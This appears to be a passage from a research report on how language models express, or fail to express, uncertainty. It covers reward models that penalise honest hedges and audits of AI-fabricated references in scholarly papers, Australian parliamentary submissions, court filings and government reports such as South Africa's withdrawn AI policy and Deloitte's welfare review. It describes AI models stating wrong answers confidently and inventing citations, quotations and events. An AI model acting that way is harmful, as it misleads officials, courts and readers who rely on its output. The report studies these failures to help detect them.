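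Current models do hedge some answers unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 40.2 per cent for unhedged answers. These figures imply that about 44 of every 100 answers were wrong, and that a reader who discarded every hedged answer would remove about 11 of those errors and lose about six right answers. The AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones by their wording was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. However, the paper classes just 2.1 per cent of wrong answers as assertive and puts most of the rest in a middle category.

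The same study included questions that left out something essential, much as an official might ask what "the Water Act" requires without naming a country. When models answered such questions anyway, 52.0 per cent of the answers were wrong. The models stated what they had assumed or noted that something was missing in only 27 of the 471 answers. This is a serious weakness for policy work, where requests often leave the jurisdiction or date unstated.

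Which hedge a model chooses is even less informative than whether it hedges. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use words like "perhaps" consistently, even if differently from people. They told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to hedge when uncertain, and calculated each model's average internal confidence when it used each expression. An expression's average on one set of questions differed from GPT-5's confidence on other sets by a mean of 26 points, compared with 11 points on further questions from the same set.

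Most models ranked the expressions similarly across sets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. An official who reads "a likely saving" in one paragraph and "a possible saving" in another shouldn't assume that the model was surer of the first.

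Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that training a model to reason before it answers did not by itself bring its wording closer to its confidence, even though such a model can express doubt as it works. One model they tested, QwQ-32B, solved 87 per cent of a set of olympiad mathematics problems but only 11 per cent of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. On a scale from 0 to 1, the decisiveness of its written reasoning fell only from 0.75 on the mathematics problems to 0.55 on the exam questions.

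Some of that overconfidence was in the model's internal confidence, not just its wording. On the harder questions, three estimates of QwQ's internal confidence still ranged from 0.61 to 0.82. These estimates measure confidence in the steps of the reasoning, which can be sound even when the final answer is wrong. They also disagreed about the same text. For a smaller DeepSeek model, the match between wording and confidence was 0.78 by one estimate and 0.66 by another. Results from experiments that rely on a single estimate, including those of Yona and colleagues and of Liu and Cohan, are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest.

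### What tuning and raters reward

Post-training is the most studied explanation for the missing hedges. OpenAI published an early sign of its effects in 2023. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often those options were right, but afterwards they matched much less well. Because the result concerns internal probabilities, it doesn't show that post-training makes a model sound more certain.

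Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often models express certainty or doubt. They put exam questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, in over 125,000 queries. With a plain exam prompt, at most about 5 per cent of the answers contained any such wording. The share rose to 16 per cent when they asked the models to explain their reasoning step by step. When they asked the models to express their confidence, most models used expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", more often than expressions of doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47 per cent of the time.

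The researchers then compared versions of GPT-3 from different stages of training. The pretrained version and one that OpenAI had tuned only on sample answers used more expressions of doubt than of certainty. The version that had also been trained on human preferences used more expressions of certainty. This points to preference training as a cause, although commercial versions of a model may differ in other ways too.

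In preference training, people pick which of two answers they prefer, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues tested one public reward model on questions about capital cities. Its average score was 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for answers that expressed certainty and −1.86 for answers that expressed doubt.

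The human choices behind such models also favour texts without expressions of doubt, but only slightly. In four public collections, 5.02 per cent of the rejected texts contained an expression of doubt, compared with 4.47 per cent of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also a little more common among the rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked doubt more than they liked certainty. The hedged texts may also have been worse in other respects.

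Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, isolated the effect of hedging by giving five reward models the same answers with and without the opening phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Four of the models were newer than the one Zhou and colleagues had tested, and most of those four were near the top of a public ranking. All five scored wrong answers significantly higher without the hedge, although a sound reward model should score the hedged version higher because it warns the reader. Adding the hedge to the right answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6 per cent on average.

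A language model trained to maximise such scores would score lower when it hedged, whether or not its answer was right. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar effect for benchmarks, but this one penalises an honest "probably" as well as an "I don't know".

Fein and colleagues also reduced the bias by locating the pattern of activity that distinguished hedged from plain answers and subtracting it. Afterwards, each reward model tended to score plain wording higher on questions where it could pick out the right answer, and hedged wording higher where it couldn't. The reward models evidently already had the information needed to reward hedges in the right places. However, the test used exam questions with known answers, and a reward model may be much less able to judge whether a claim about Calvenian wells is true.

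Language models that act as graders have a similar bias. For *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash review 504 scientific papers in several rewritten versions. All three gave a confident version lower scores when it contained added hedges. Adding emphatic words to a cautious version lowered its scores further. If a ministry had one model improve a draft until another approved of it, removing the hedges would probably be among the first changes.

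Developers sometimes penalise hedging deliberately, because a model that is penalised for false statements but not for vague ones will learn to be vague. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, limits the number of hedges in each description according to its length. Hedges over the limit reduce the reward, whether or not they are justified. One extra hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, and five multiply it by about 0.607.

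Together, these experiments show that common training signals discourage hedging. How much this explains the behaviour of current commercial models is uncertain, because their developers keep most reward models and preference data private.

### Hedges in finished documents

The format of a document could also keep a model from expressing doubt. A standard reference has places for an author, a year and a title, but none for a note that the year may be wrong. Formal prose generally does allow hedging. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) describes it as the standard way for academic authors to express uncertainty, so a model that imitated research articles faithfully would hedge often, though not necessarily in the right places.

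Some academic writing has become less cautious since language models arrived. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedges in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed level. But an earlier count of 2,652 articles in the journal *Science* found that hedging had already declined between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that hedging declined in abstracts of preprints on AI, statistics and quantitative biology but increased in medical ones. Language models may well have contributed to the recent declines, but they haven't made all scientific writing less cautious.

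Comparisons of human and model texts also conflict. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people used hedging words roughly 40 per cent more often than models when trying to sway somebody answering a quiz. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), by contrast, found about twice as many markers of "performed" hesitancy in texts by models as in texts by people, whether expert or not. The paper distinguishes this from genuine doubt about a particular claim. A brief might include the caveat that "the evidence may be subject to limitations" and then state an invented figure without qualification.

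Counting words can't identify such a brief. It would also mislead in policy documents, where the "may" in "farmers may apply for an exemption" grants permission and doesn't express doubt.

Editing by a language model can remove expressions of doubt from a draft. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models took out the first-person voice when they edited essays, which would remove statements such as "I could not confirm this". It also found that people who relied heavily on a model produced essays with more statistics and appeals to expert opinion, the kinds of claim that most need a source. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), models that shortened transcripts of Japanese medical videos tended to drop conversational hedges. Formal hedges increased in some conditions, but not enough to offset the loss.

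Revision doesn't always have this effect. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compared 43 reports by leaderless teams of models with 43 by teams in which a superior could send a draft back. The second group contained about 53 per cent more hedges per 1,000 words. More hedges aren't necessarily better ones, but the result is evidence that the report format doesn't inevitably remove them.

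Models hedge in both chat and documents, but their hedges are a poor guide to which claims are doubtful. The loss of hedges in drafting can explain only part of the problem, because about three-quarters of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* contained no hedge to begin with. None of these studies counted hedges in policy briefs or asked a model for the same facts first in conversation and then in a finished document, so they did not measure how much doubt disappears between the two.

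### What readers do with a hedge

Better hedging would help only if readers paid attention to it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a quiz on obscure capital cities, in which an AI called Marvin offered answers, half of them wrong. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up. Each version of the experiment had 25 players, all in the United States.

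In one version, players saw only the opening words of Marvin's answers. They relied on about 90 per cent of the answers that began with an expression of certainty, and on almost as high a share of those that began with neither certainty nor doubt. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90 per cent of the time. The players therefore treated the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty.

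In the other versions, players saw whole answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. The table shows how often they chose well.

| Marvin's behaviour | Rounds with misleading wording | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged only wrong answers | none | 97% over the whole game |
| Gave five wrong answers with certainty | 76% | 86% |
| Gave five right answers with doubt | 66% | 98% |

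Needless doubt hurt the players more at first, because they looked up answers they could have used, but they recovered completely once it stopped. Misplaced certainty did lasting damage, and those players also began to rely on some of Marvin's hedged answers, all of which were wrong. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of players to remove careless ones, so ordinary readers may learn more slowly. Readers of policy briefs also seldom find out within seconds whether a claim was true.

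*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the effect of hedging depends on which answers are hedged. When the experimenters, who knew the right answers, hedged every wrong answer and no right ones, people accepted 34 per cent of the wrong answers instead of 59 per cent. Acceptance of right answers barely changed. But when the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on right answers. Acceptance fell by 16 percentage points for wrong answers and 18 for right ones, and neither change was statistically significant. Hedges from a real model may therefore make readers more sceptical in general without helping them find the errors.

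Yona and colleagues cite a more encouraging user study by Sunnie Kim and others (2024), which suggests that doubt expressed in words can reduce overreliance on a model. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For all three models tested, readers' confidence came closer to the model's accuracy, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

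Some readers ignore such signals. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants used marks on doubtful words to decide what to check, but others said they just trusted the AI. Several complained that they didn't know how the system had calculated its uncertainty. Readers may still notice problems in how models present their claims. For *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Müller, Steiger and colleagues had 193 people try to provoke errors from chatbots and then rate the chatbots from −1 to 1. Factual accuracy averaged 0.34, the ease of verifying sources 0.18 and freedom from deceptive presentation 0.09. The researchers didn't compare these impressions with actual error rates.

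If a model hedged every sentence, its hedges would not show readers which claims are more likely to be wrong. In the invented example of 100 questions, the model gave 35 wrong answers, 30 of them among the 50 about the provincial rules. If it hedged only those 50, the official could find 30 of the 35 errors by checking half the answers. If it hedged all 100, she would have to check them all, and would probably check none.

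### Prompts and rewards for honest doubt

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to hedge. In 2024, Yona and colleagues told the models they tested to hedge exactly when they were uncertain. This raised Gemini Ultra's faithfulness score on obscure questions from 0.54 to 0.70, the best result in the study. When they also gave it four sample answers, two confident and two hedged, the score fell to 0.53. GPT-4 reached 0.63 with sample answers. Even in the best cases, wording correlated only weakly with confidence, because the models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and firmly stated others that kept changing.

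*MetaFaith* (2025) tested more elaborate prompts that ask a model to reflect on its own uncertainty. Its most successful prompt improved ordinary models, but Gani and colleagues found that such prompts largely failed to help models that reason before answering. An instruction to "flag anything you are unsure of" will probably add some hedges to a brief, but the official can't assume the unflagged sentences are reliable.

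Training can address the problem more directly by rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues are among several groups that have built the reward from a measure of calibration such as the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence c, the average penalty is

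p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The average penalty is smallest when the stated confidence, c, equals the true chance of being right, p. For one of the provincial answers, with p at 0.4, the average penalty is 0.49 for stating 90 per cent and 0.24 for stating 40 per cent. This score can't be the only reward, though, because a model could get a perfect result by always giving wrong answers and stating a confidence of zero.

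Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, rewarded a model for right answers, for calibration, and for matching each sentence's stated confidence to the model's consistency over repeated answers. They also had the model predict how well its stated confidence would match that consistency. An answer that scored above average earned extra credit if the prediction was accurate. After training, a separate model converted the numerical confidence levels into suitable hedges and rewrote the text around them.

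The researchers trained the model on only one dataset, but the method worked on ten tasks and preserved the accuracy of the answers. Feedback on the model's predictions improved results by up to 63 per cent over ordinary reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred the method's hedges to those of the strongest earlier method 96 per cent of the time, judging by qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. The researchers didn't test whether readers made better decisions.

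Keeping the numbers separate from the wording would suit policy work, because a ministry could produce a cautious version for its analysts and a shorter one for the minister from the same scores. But the scores measure consistency rather than truth, so an error the model had learned from the web, such as the false repeal, would get a high score and firm wording. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" in their 2026 paper and accept that only better knowledge can remove them.

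### The cost of declining

A model can also learn to decline doubtful questions, but if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well, it will withhold many right answers too. In 2026, Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25 per cent of questions and whose confidence distinguishes right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5 per cent by declining, it would have to withhold 52 per cent of its right answers. If both error rates refer to all questions, as the figures suggest, it would answer 36 of 100 questions correctly and five wrongly and decline 59, so about one in eight of its answers would still be wrong. At an AUC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28 per cent of its right answers, and the loss would become negligible only above 0.95.

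The main argument for hedging instead of declining is that a hedged answer keeps the information and warns the reader. This argument is weaker for references and figures in a brief. An official can use "the fee is probably about 60 crowns", but a citation that is probably right is of little use until somebody looks it up.

Training models to admit errors has had limited success. Cheang and colleagues' training worked much better on errors about subjects their model knew nothing about than on errors caused by misleading associations. Yona and colleagues cite an experiment by Joglekar and others (2025) in which models learned to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules but did not extend this to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues suggest that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally. They also cite several findings that longer reasoning increases hallucination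 and makes models less likely to abstain.

Published rates of abstention and error are hard to compare because they have different denominators. The table applies four measures to the answers GPT-5-mini and o4-mini gave on SimpleQA without the instruction to guess.

| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 16% | 21% |
| Right, of questions attempted | 43% | 21% |
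| F1, the harmonic mean of the two shares above | 23% | 21% |
| Right minus wrong, in points | −5 | −56 |

The two models are almost equal on F1, the summary score that came with SimpleQA, although one makes nearly four times as many errors. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones separates them clearly. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses this method in its Omniscience Index, and it is more relevant for a brief that nobody will check thoroughly.

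Most leading models still tend to answer rather than decline. In the *SimpleQA Verified* results that Yona and colleagues plot, most models declined few questions, and the models that made fewer errors did so mainly by declining more. Claude Opus 4.8 often declined in the test of biomedical references, but that test used direct requests, to which declining is a complete reply. A model halfway through a brief can decline only by leaving a gap in the text or writing that it has no source.

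## Audits of published papers, submissions and court filings

A model's false references do little harm if somebody removes them before publication. Audits count the ones that remain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025.

The papers came from four collections. Three are preprint servers, where scholars post papers before journals review them: arXiv (mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). SSRN is the closest to policy work. The fourth, PubMed Central, archives mostly biomedical journal articles, and the researchers took a random tenth of its recent papers.

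### From unmatched references to an estimate

Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1 per cent of the references. Many of the others weren't academic works or had titles that the software had extracted incorrectly. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed the non-academic ones, which cut the unmatched share from 4.9 to 2.33 per cent, and a second attempt at extracting the titles cut it to 1.54 per cent. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the remaining references. A reference passed if Google Scholar had a clear record of the work or showed that several papers cited the same title.

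The audit is less informative about policy writing because it removes non-academic sources. It would keep an invented study by Aldane and Kosti but would probably drop an invented Audit Office report before anybody searched for it. The Google Scholar rule could also accept a fabricated title that several papers had already cited. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles that have no real publication behind them and appear in Google Scholar only because papers cite them.

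A reference that fails every step may still be real, since databases lack some works and authors sometimes garble titles. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as normal and counted only the rise above it. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 of every 100,000 references went unmatched before 2023 and 1,400 do now, they would attribute 400 of the 1,400 to language models but couldn't tell which 400.

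| Collection | References checked | Estimated share nonexistent, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025. That number is less exact than it looks because PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total, and its figure of 8,140 is evidently extrapolated from the one-in-ten sample. Zhao and colleagues consider the total a lower bound because they counted only nonexistent titles and allowed for spelling and formatting errors.

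SSRN's rate is about one reference in 52, roughly five times arXiv's. All four rates are far below those in experiments where researchers ask models for references, presumably because authors find many references themselves and check some of the others.

The estimate assumes that ordinary matching failures would have stayed at their old level without language models. That could be wrong if, for example, authors began citing more works too recent for the databases. But papers whose abstracts contained more wording typical of language models also had more nonexistent references. Across arXiv subfields, the correlation between estimated model use and nonexistent references was 0.44. Language models are therefore probably a major cause, although the correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields.

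The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the later arrival of AI search and research assistants, which collect citations automatically. They didn't test this, and their data end before the release of the 2026 models.

### A few false references in many papers

Most of the affected papers contained only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that nonexistent references are spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few.

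Their figures for SSRN fit that conclusion less well. The share of SSRN papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by 2.0 points. If those papers have reference lists of ordinary length, they alone contribute at least 1.0 of SSRN's 1.91 points. A small group of such papers may therefore account for half or more of the nonexistent references in law and social science.

When errors are few, spot checks often miss them. If a brief has 40 references and two are false, an official who looks up five at random has a 76 per cent chance of missing both.

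Papers with nonexistent references tended to come from small teams and less experienced authors. Zhao and colleagues compared the last-named author, often the senior one, with authors on other papers from the same field and month. By 2022, last authors on affected SSRN papers had published 73 per cent fewer papers. The gap was about 62 per cent on arXiv and 27 per cent in PubMed Central, and by 2025 it had largely closed because these authors had begun publishing much more. One explanation is that researchers who know a literature less well are slower to notice a work that doesn't exist. A generalist writing about Calvenian water law would have the same difficulty.

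The invented references on arXiv often had invented authors too. When the names matched real researchers, those researchers had 69 per cent more publications and 58 per cent more citations than the people credited in comparable real references. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar error when it credited Karpathy with a famous paper by other people. Zhao and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that fabricated references favour men.

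Even the real references in affected papers tended to be to work by prominent authors. A policy brief with the same bias could pass every citation check and still omit an important local study.

### What moderators and journals remove

Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators and found that 2.2 per cent of their references were nonexistent by August 2025, far more than in accepted papers. An estimated 78.8 per cent of all nonexistent references submitted still passed moderation. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they catch false references mainly when a manuscript has other faults.

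The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their peer-reviewed, published versions and report that 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references remained. The sample excludes any preprints that journals rejected over their references. Any real works among the unmatched references would raise the 85.3 per cent figure, since editors had no reason to delete them.

Publishers may therefore stop more fake citations than the 85.3 per cent suggests. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) interviewed Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a citation checker. He said the tool flags about ten times as many problematic citations when it screens submissions as when it analyses published work. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told them she had rejected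 a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references. She finds them by checking suspicious entries by hand, which she didn't do before 2025.

A journal's prestige is a limited guide to whether its references exist. In PubMed Central, the most influential tenth of journals had markedly fewer nonexistent references, and the least influential tenth had markedly more. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11 to 0.24 per cent with no clear pattern.

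### Why *Nature*'s estimate differs

*Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI analysed just over 4,000 publications from 2025, sampled from five large publishers. Grounded AI's software scored each publication by how many serious citation problems it had and how closely they resembled the errors in 20,000 papers the company had generated with language models. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a work that didn't seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were genuine, and the remaining 13 were unclear.

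Naddaf and Quill estimate that more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 contain invalid references, extrapolating from 65 in a sample of about 4,000. Allowing for sampling error alone, the number could be anywhere from roughly 86,000 to 141,000.

This total is similar to Zhao and colleagues' 146,932, but *Nature*'s figure is for publications and theirs is for invented references. A paper with five invented references adds one to *Nature*'s total and five to theirs. *Nature*'s estimate also covers all scholarly publishing, while theirs covers four collections.

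The share of papers with at least one false reference is easier to compare. *Nature* found 1.6 per cent. In Zhao and colleagues' collections, the share rose by 2 to 23 percentage points. *Nature*'s figure is probably too low, because the software flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand, and large publishers have more resources for checking references than small ones. But the journalists didn't subtract a baseline for human error, and doing so would have lowered the figure. Naddaf and Quill also cite an analysis of nearly 18,000 computer-science conference papers, in which the share with a potentially hallucinated reference rose from about 0.3 per cent in 2024 to 2.6 per cent in 2025.

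### Errors people make themselves

Authors have always misspelled names, given wrong years or DOIs, and cited sources for claims the sources don't make. Naddaf and Quill describe these errors but give no rate for them. The unmatched share before 2023 doesn't provide that rate, because it also includes software failures and works missing from the databases. Subtracting that share removes ordinary human errors from the total without anyone identifying them, but it can't be used to judge a particular paper.

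The cause of a single false reference may be impossible to establish without asking the author. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, found that a paper in a dental journal had cited one of his preprints under an altered title, with *Nature* as the journal and a DOI that didn't lead to the preprint. A careless person could have made any of those mistakes. One of the dental paper's authors explained that the reference came from a language model, and the journal corrected it.

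Models can also corrupt references that a person chose and read. Naddaf and Quill mention authors who use a model only to format a reference list and don't notice that it has reworded titles or added entries.

### Submissions to the Australian parliament

Parliamentary committees use evidence from experts, organisations and the public when they recommend policy. In 2026, the *Guardian* analysed submissions to inquiries of the current Australian parliament. According to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk, the *Guardian* wrote a program that extracted references and compared them with academic databases. Journalists then examined the submissions with a high share of unmatched references and identified at least 39 containing apparently invented references. Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026) gives the same number, but for submissions with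 either invented references or incorrect summaries of research.

One submission, to an inquiry about domestic violence and suicide, attributed a nonexistent study to Divna Haslam, a clinical psychologist at the University of Queensland. It also misrepresented her team's actual research. Haslam found that a Google AI service treated the invented study as genuine and summarised it, so an official checking the reference there would have received false confirmation.

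The *Guardian* doesn't regard 39 as the full extent of the problem. Its method can't detect model-written text that contains no citations. The journalists examined only submissions with many unmatched references, so they would also tend to miss one invented study among 30 real ones, which is the most common pattern in academic papers. Neither account gives the total number of submissions, which is needed to calculate a rate.

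More than 100 submissions contained links with a tag that ChatGPT adds automatically. The tag shows that somebody got the link through ChatGPT, but they may have used it only to search and then read the page. When the *Guardian* contacted people who had made the submissions, some didn't know that AI tools could invent references. Others knew but hadn't checked carefully enough.

### Court decisions about invented law

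Opposing parties have a reason to look up every case cited in a court filing. Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't try to cover every false citation in court filings.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Willison (2025) gave an early count of 116, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) later gave 712.

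| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The growth may have stopped accelerating. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's finding that cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. However, counts for recent quarters can look low at first because some decisions come to light months later.

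National counts use different rules. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that Courtready, a Canadian site, had found 284 decisions by 4 November, 230 of which concerned rulings that don't exist. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts 100 British cases, including suspected ones.

In the US, 885 of the entries involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how many false citations went unchallenged.

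*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem widely known in 2023. Lawyers for a man suing an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more false citations. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" A court in Western Australia had dismissed an appeal that relied on fictitious authorities six weeks before the *Mata* ruling.

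Courts find many errors that the audits of academic papers can't detect. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarises an analysis by the firm LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were citations to cases that don't exist, 26 per cent were misrepresentations of real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations. A check that each case exists would have missed nearly half of them.

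In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a lawyer from representing applicants for two years. According to the Court's *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026), a single set of her observations cited nonexistent cases, nonexistent paragraphs of real judgments, and real decisions that plainly contradicted her argument. Charlotin lists a 2025 Canadian dispute in which a lawyer relied on a statute, the "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act", that the tribunal found does not exist.

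A correction can make a document harder to check. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers in Oregon deleted fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup. The financial penalty, about $110,000, is the largest in the database for an American case involving a lawyer. An official who deleted only the reference to Aldane and Kosti from the Calvenian brief would likewise leave in the claim it was supposed to support.

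### Claims with no reference to look up

Models sometimes invent events. In 2023, Australian academics sent a parliamentary inquiry a submission containing case studies of wrongdoing by large consulting firms. ACS's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal* reports that one of the academics had used Google's chatbot Bard and that the case studies were fictional. A program that looks up references cannot check such a story.

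A joint committee published a submission and then had to withdraw it because it contained false information written by AI, according to iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'*. Committee staff would have to investigate such claims themselves, and Senator Richard Colbeck, discussing the case, raised doubts about their capacity to do so. A Senate inquiry into climate misinformation also received some submissions with fake AI-generated content, according to Downie (2026) in *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms*.

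Outsiders can't audit briefs that ministries keep to themselves. Zhao and colleagues expect such errors to be more common in government reports than in science and less likely to be corrected, because there is no index for checking a factual claim in a policy memo. This is plausible, but they measured only scholarly papers.

Their method would find the study by Aldane and Kosti in the Calvenian brief but would probably miss the other five faults. In court, a lawyer for one of the farmers would at least have a reason to read the Groundwater Act.

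## Government and consultancy reports found to contain fabrications

Unlike a court filing, a government report usually has no opponent with a reason to check its sources, and the department that paid for it may just want the matter settled. The cases below are known because a journalist, an academic or somebody suing the government checked the sources.

People checking real government documents have mostly found three of the six faults in the Calvenian brief: fabricated references, real sources with wrong details, and misattributed references. They find these faults when they look for the cited source.

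### South Africa's draft AI policy

In April 2026, South Africa published a draft national policy on AI. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that the draft proposed an insurance fund for people harmed by AI and several new watchdogs, including a dedicated commission. Nozulela (2026) reports that the Cabinet had approved the draft and that the public could comment from 10 April to 10 June.

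The comment period lasted 16 days. On 25 April, the news site News24 reported that the draft cited research that didn't exist, and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it the next day. The civil rights group Article One counted at least six hallucinated sources among the 67 in the bibliography, or 9 per cent, according to a letter cited by the news site iAfrica. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the share at 10 per cent or more, but only for the academic references. Both figures could describe the same six sources if no more than 60 of the 67 were academic.

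According to ITWeb, News24 found that several of the cited journals were "completely fictitious". That would be unusual, because when Walters and Wilder tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models attributed nearly all the articles they invented to real journals. The phrase may mean only that the journals never published the cited articles.

The department first said the discrepancies didn't affect the policy's substance, African Insider reports. But after an internal inquiry confirmed that sources were fictitious, Malatsi said the problem was "not a mere technical issue" because it had damaged the credibility of the whole draft, according to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*.

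Malatsi said "the most plausible explanation" was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and he promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. The notice of withdrawal appeared in the Government Gazette on 12 June, two days after the public comment period would have ended. iAfrica describes this as the first time a government has formally withdrawn an official document over AI hallucinations. Because Malatsi withdrew the whole document, nobody had to establish whether the case for a commission or an insurance fund had depended on the six false sources.

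### Deloitte's review of Australian welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte had to compare the system with the policy and business rules it was supposed to follow. The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025.

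Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen references to works that don't exist, according to VTNews' *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*. He told the Associated Press that one was a book credited to a law professor at his university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. A reader who didn't know Australian legal scholars as he did would have had no reason to question the reference.

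The report also attributed a quotation to a real Federal Court judgment that does not contain it. Rudge considered this error more serious than the false references because it misstated the law to a government that relied on the report.

Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance in September that generative AI tools "had resulted in inaccurate outputs" in some footnotes and sources, according to iAfrica. In the corrected report, Deloitte disclosed that it had used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for parts of the technical work. The tools ran on the employment department's own cloud account, according to Particle.news' *Deloitte to Repay Final Installment After Errors in A$440,000 Welfare Report*. The report the department originally published did not mention them.

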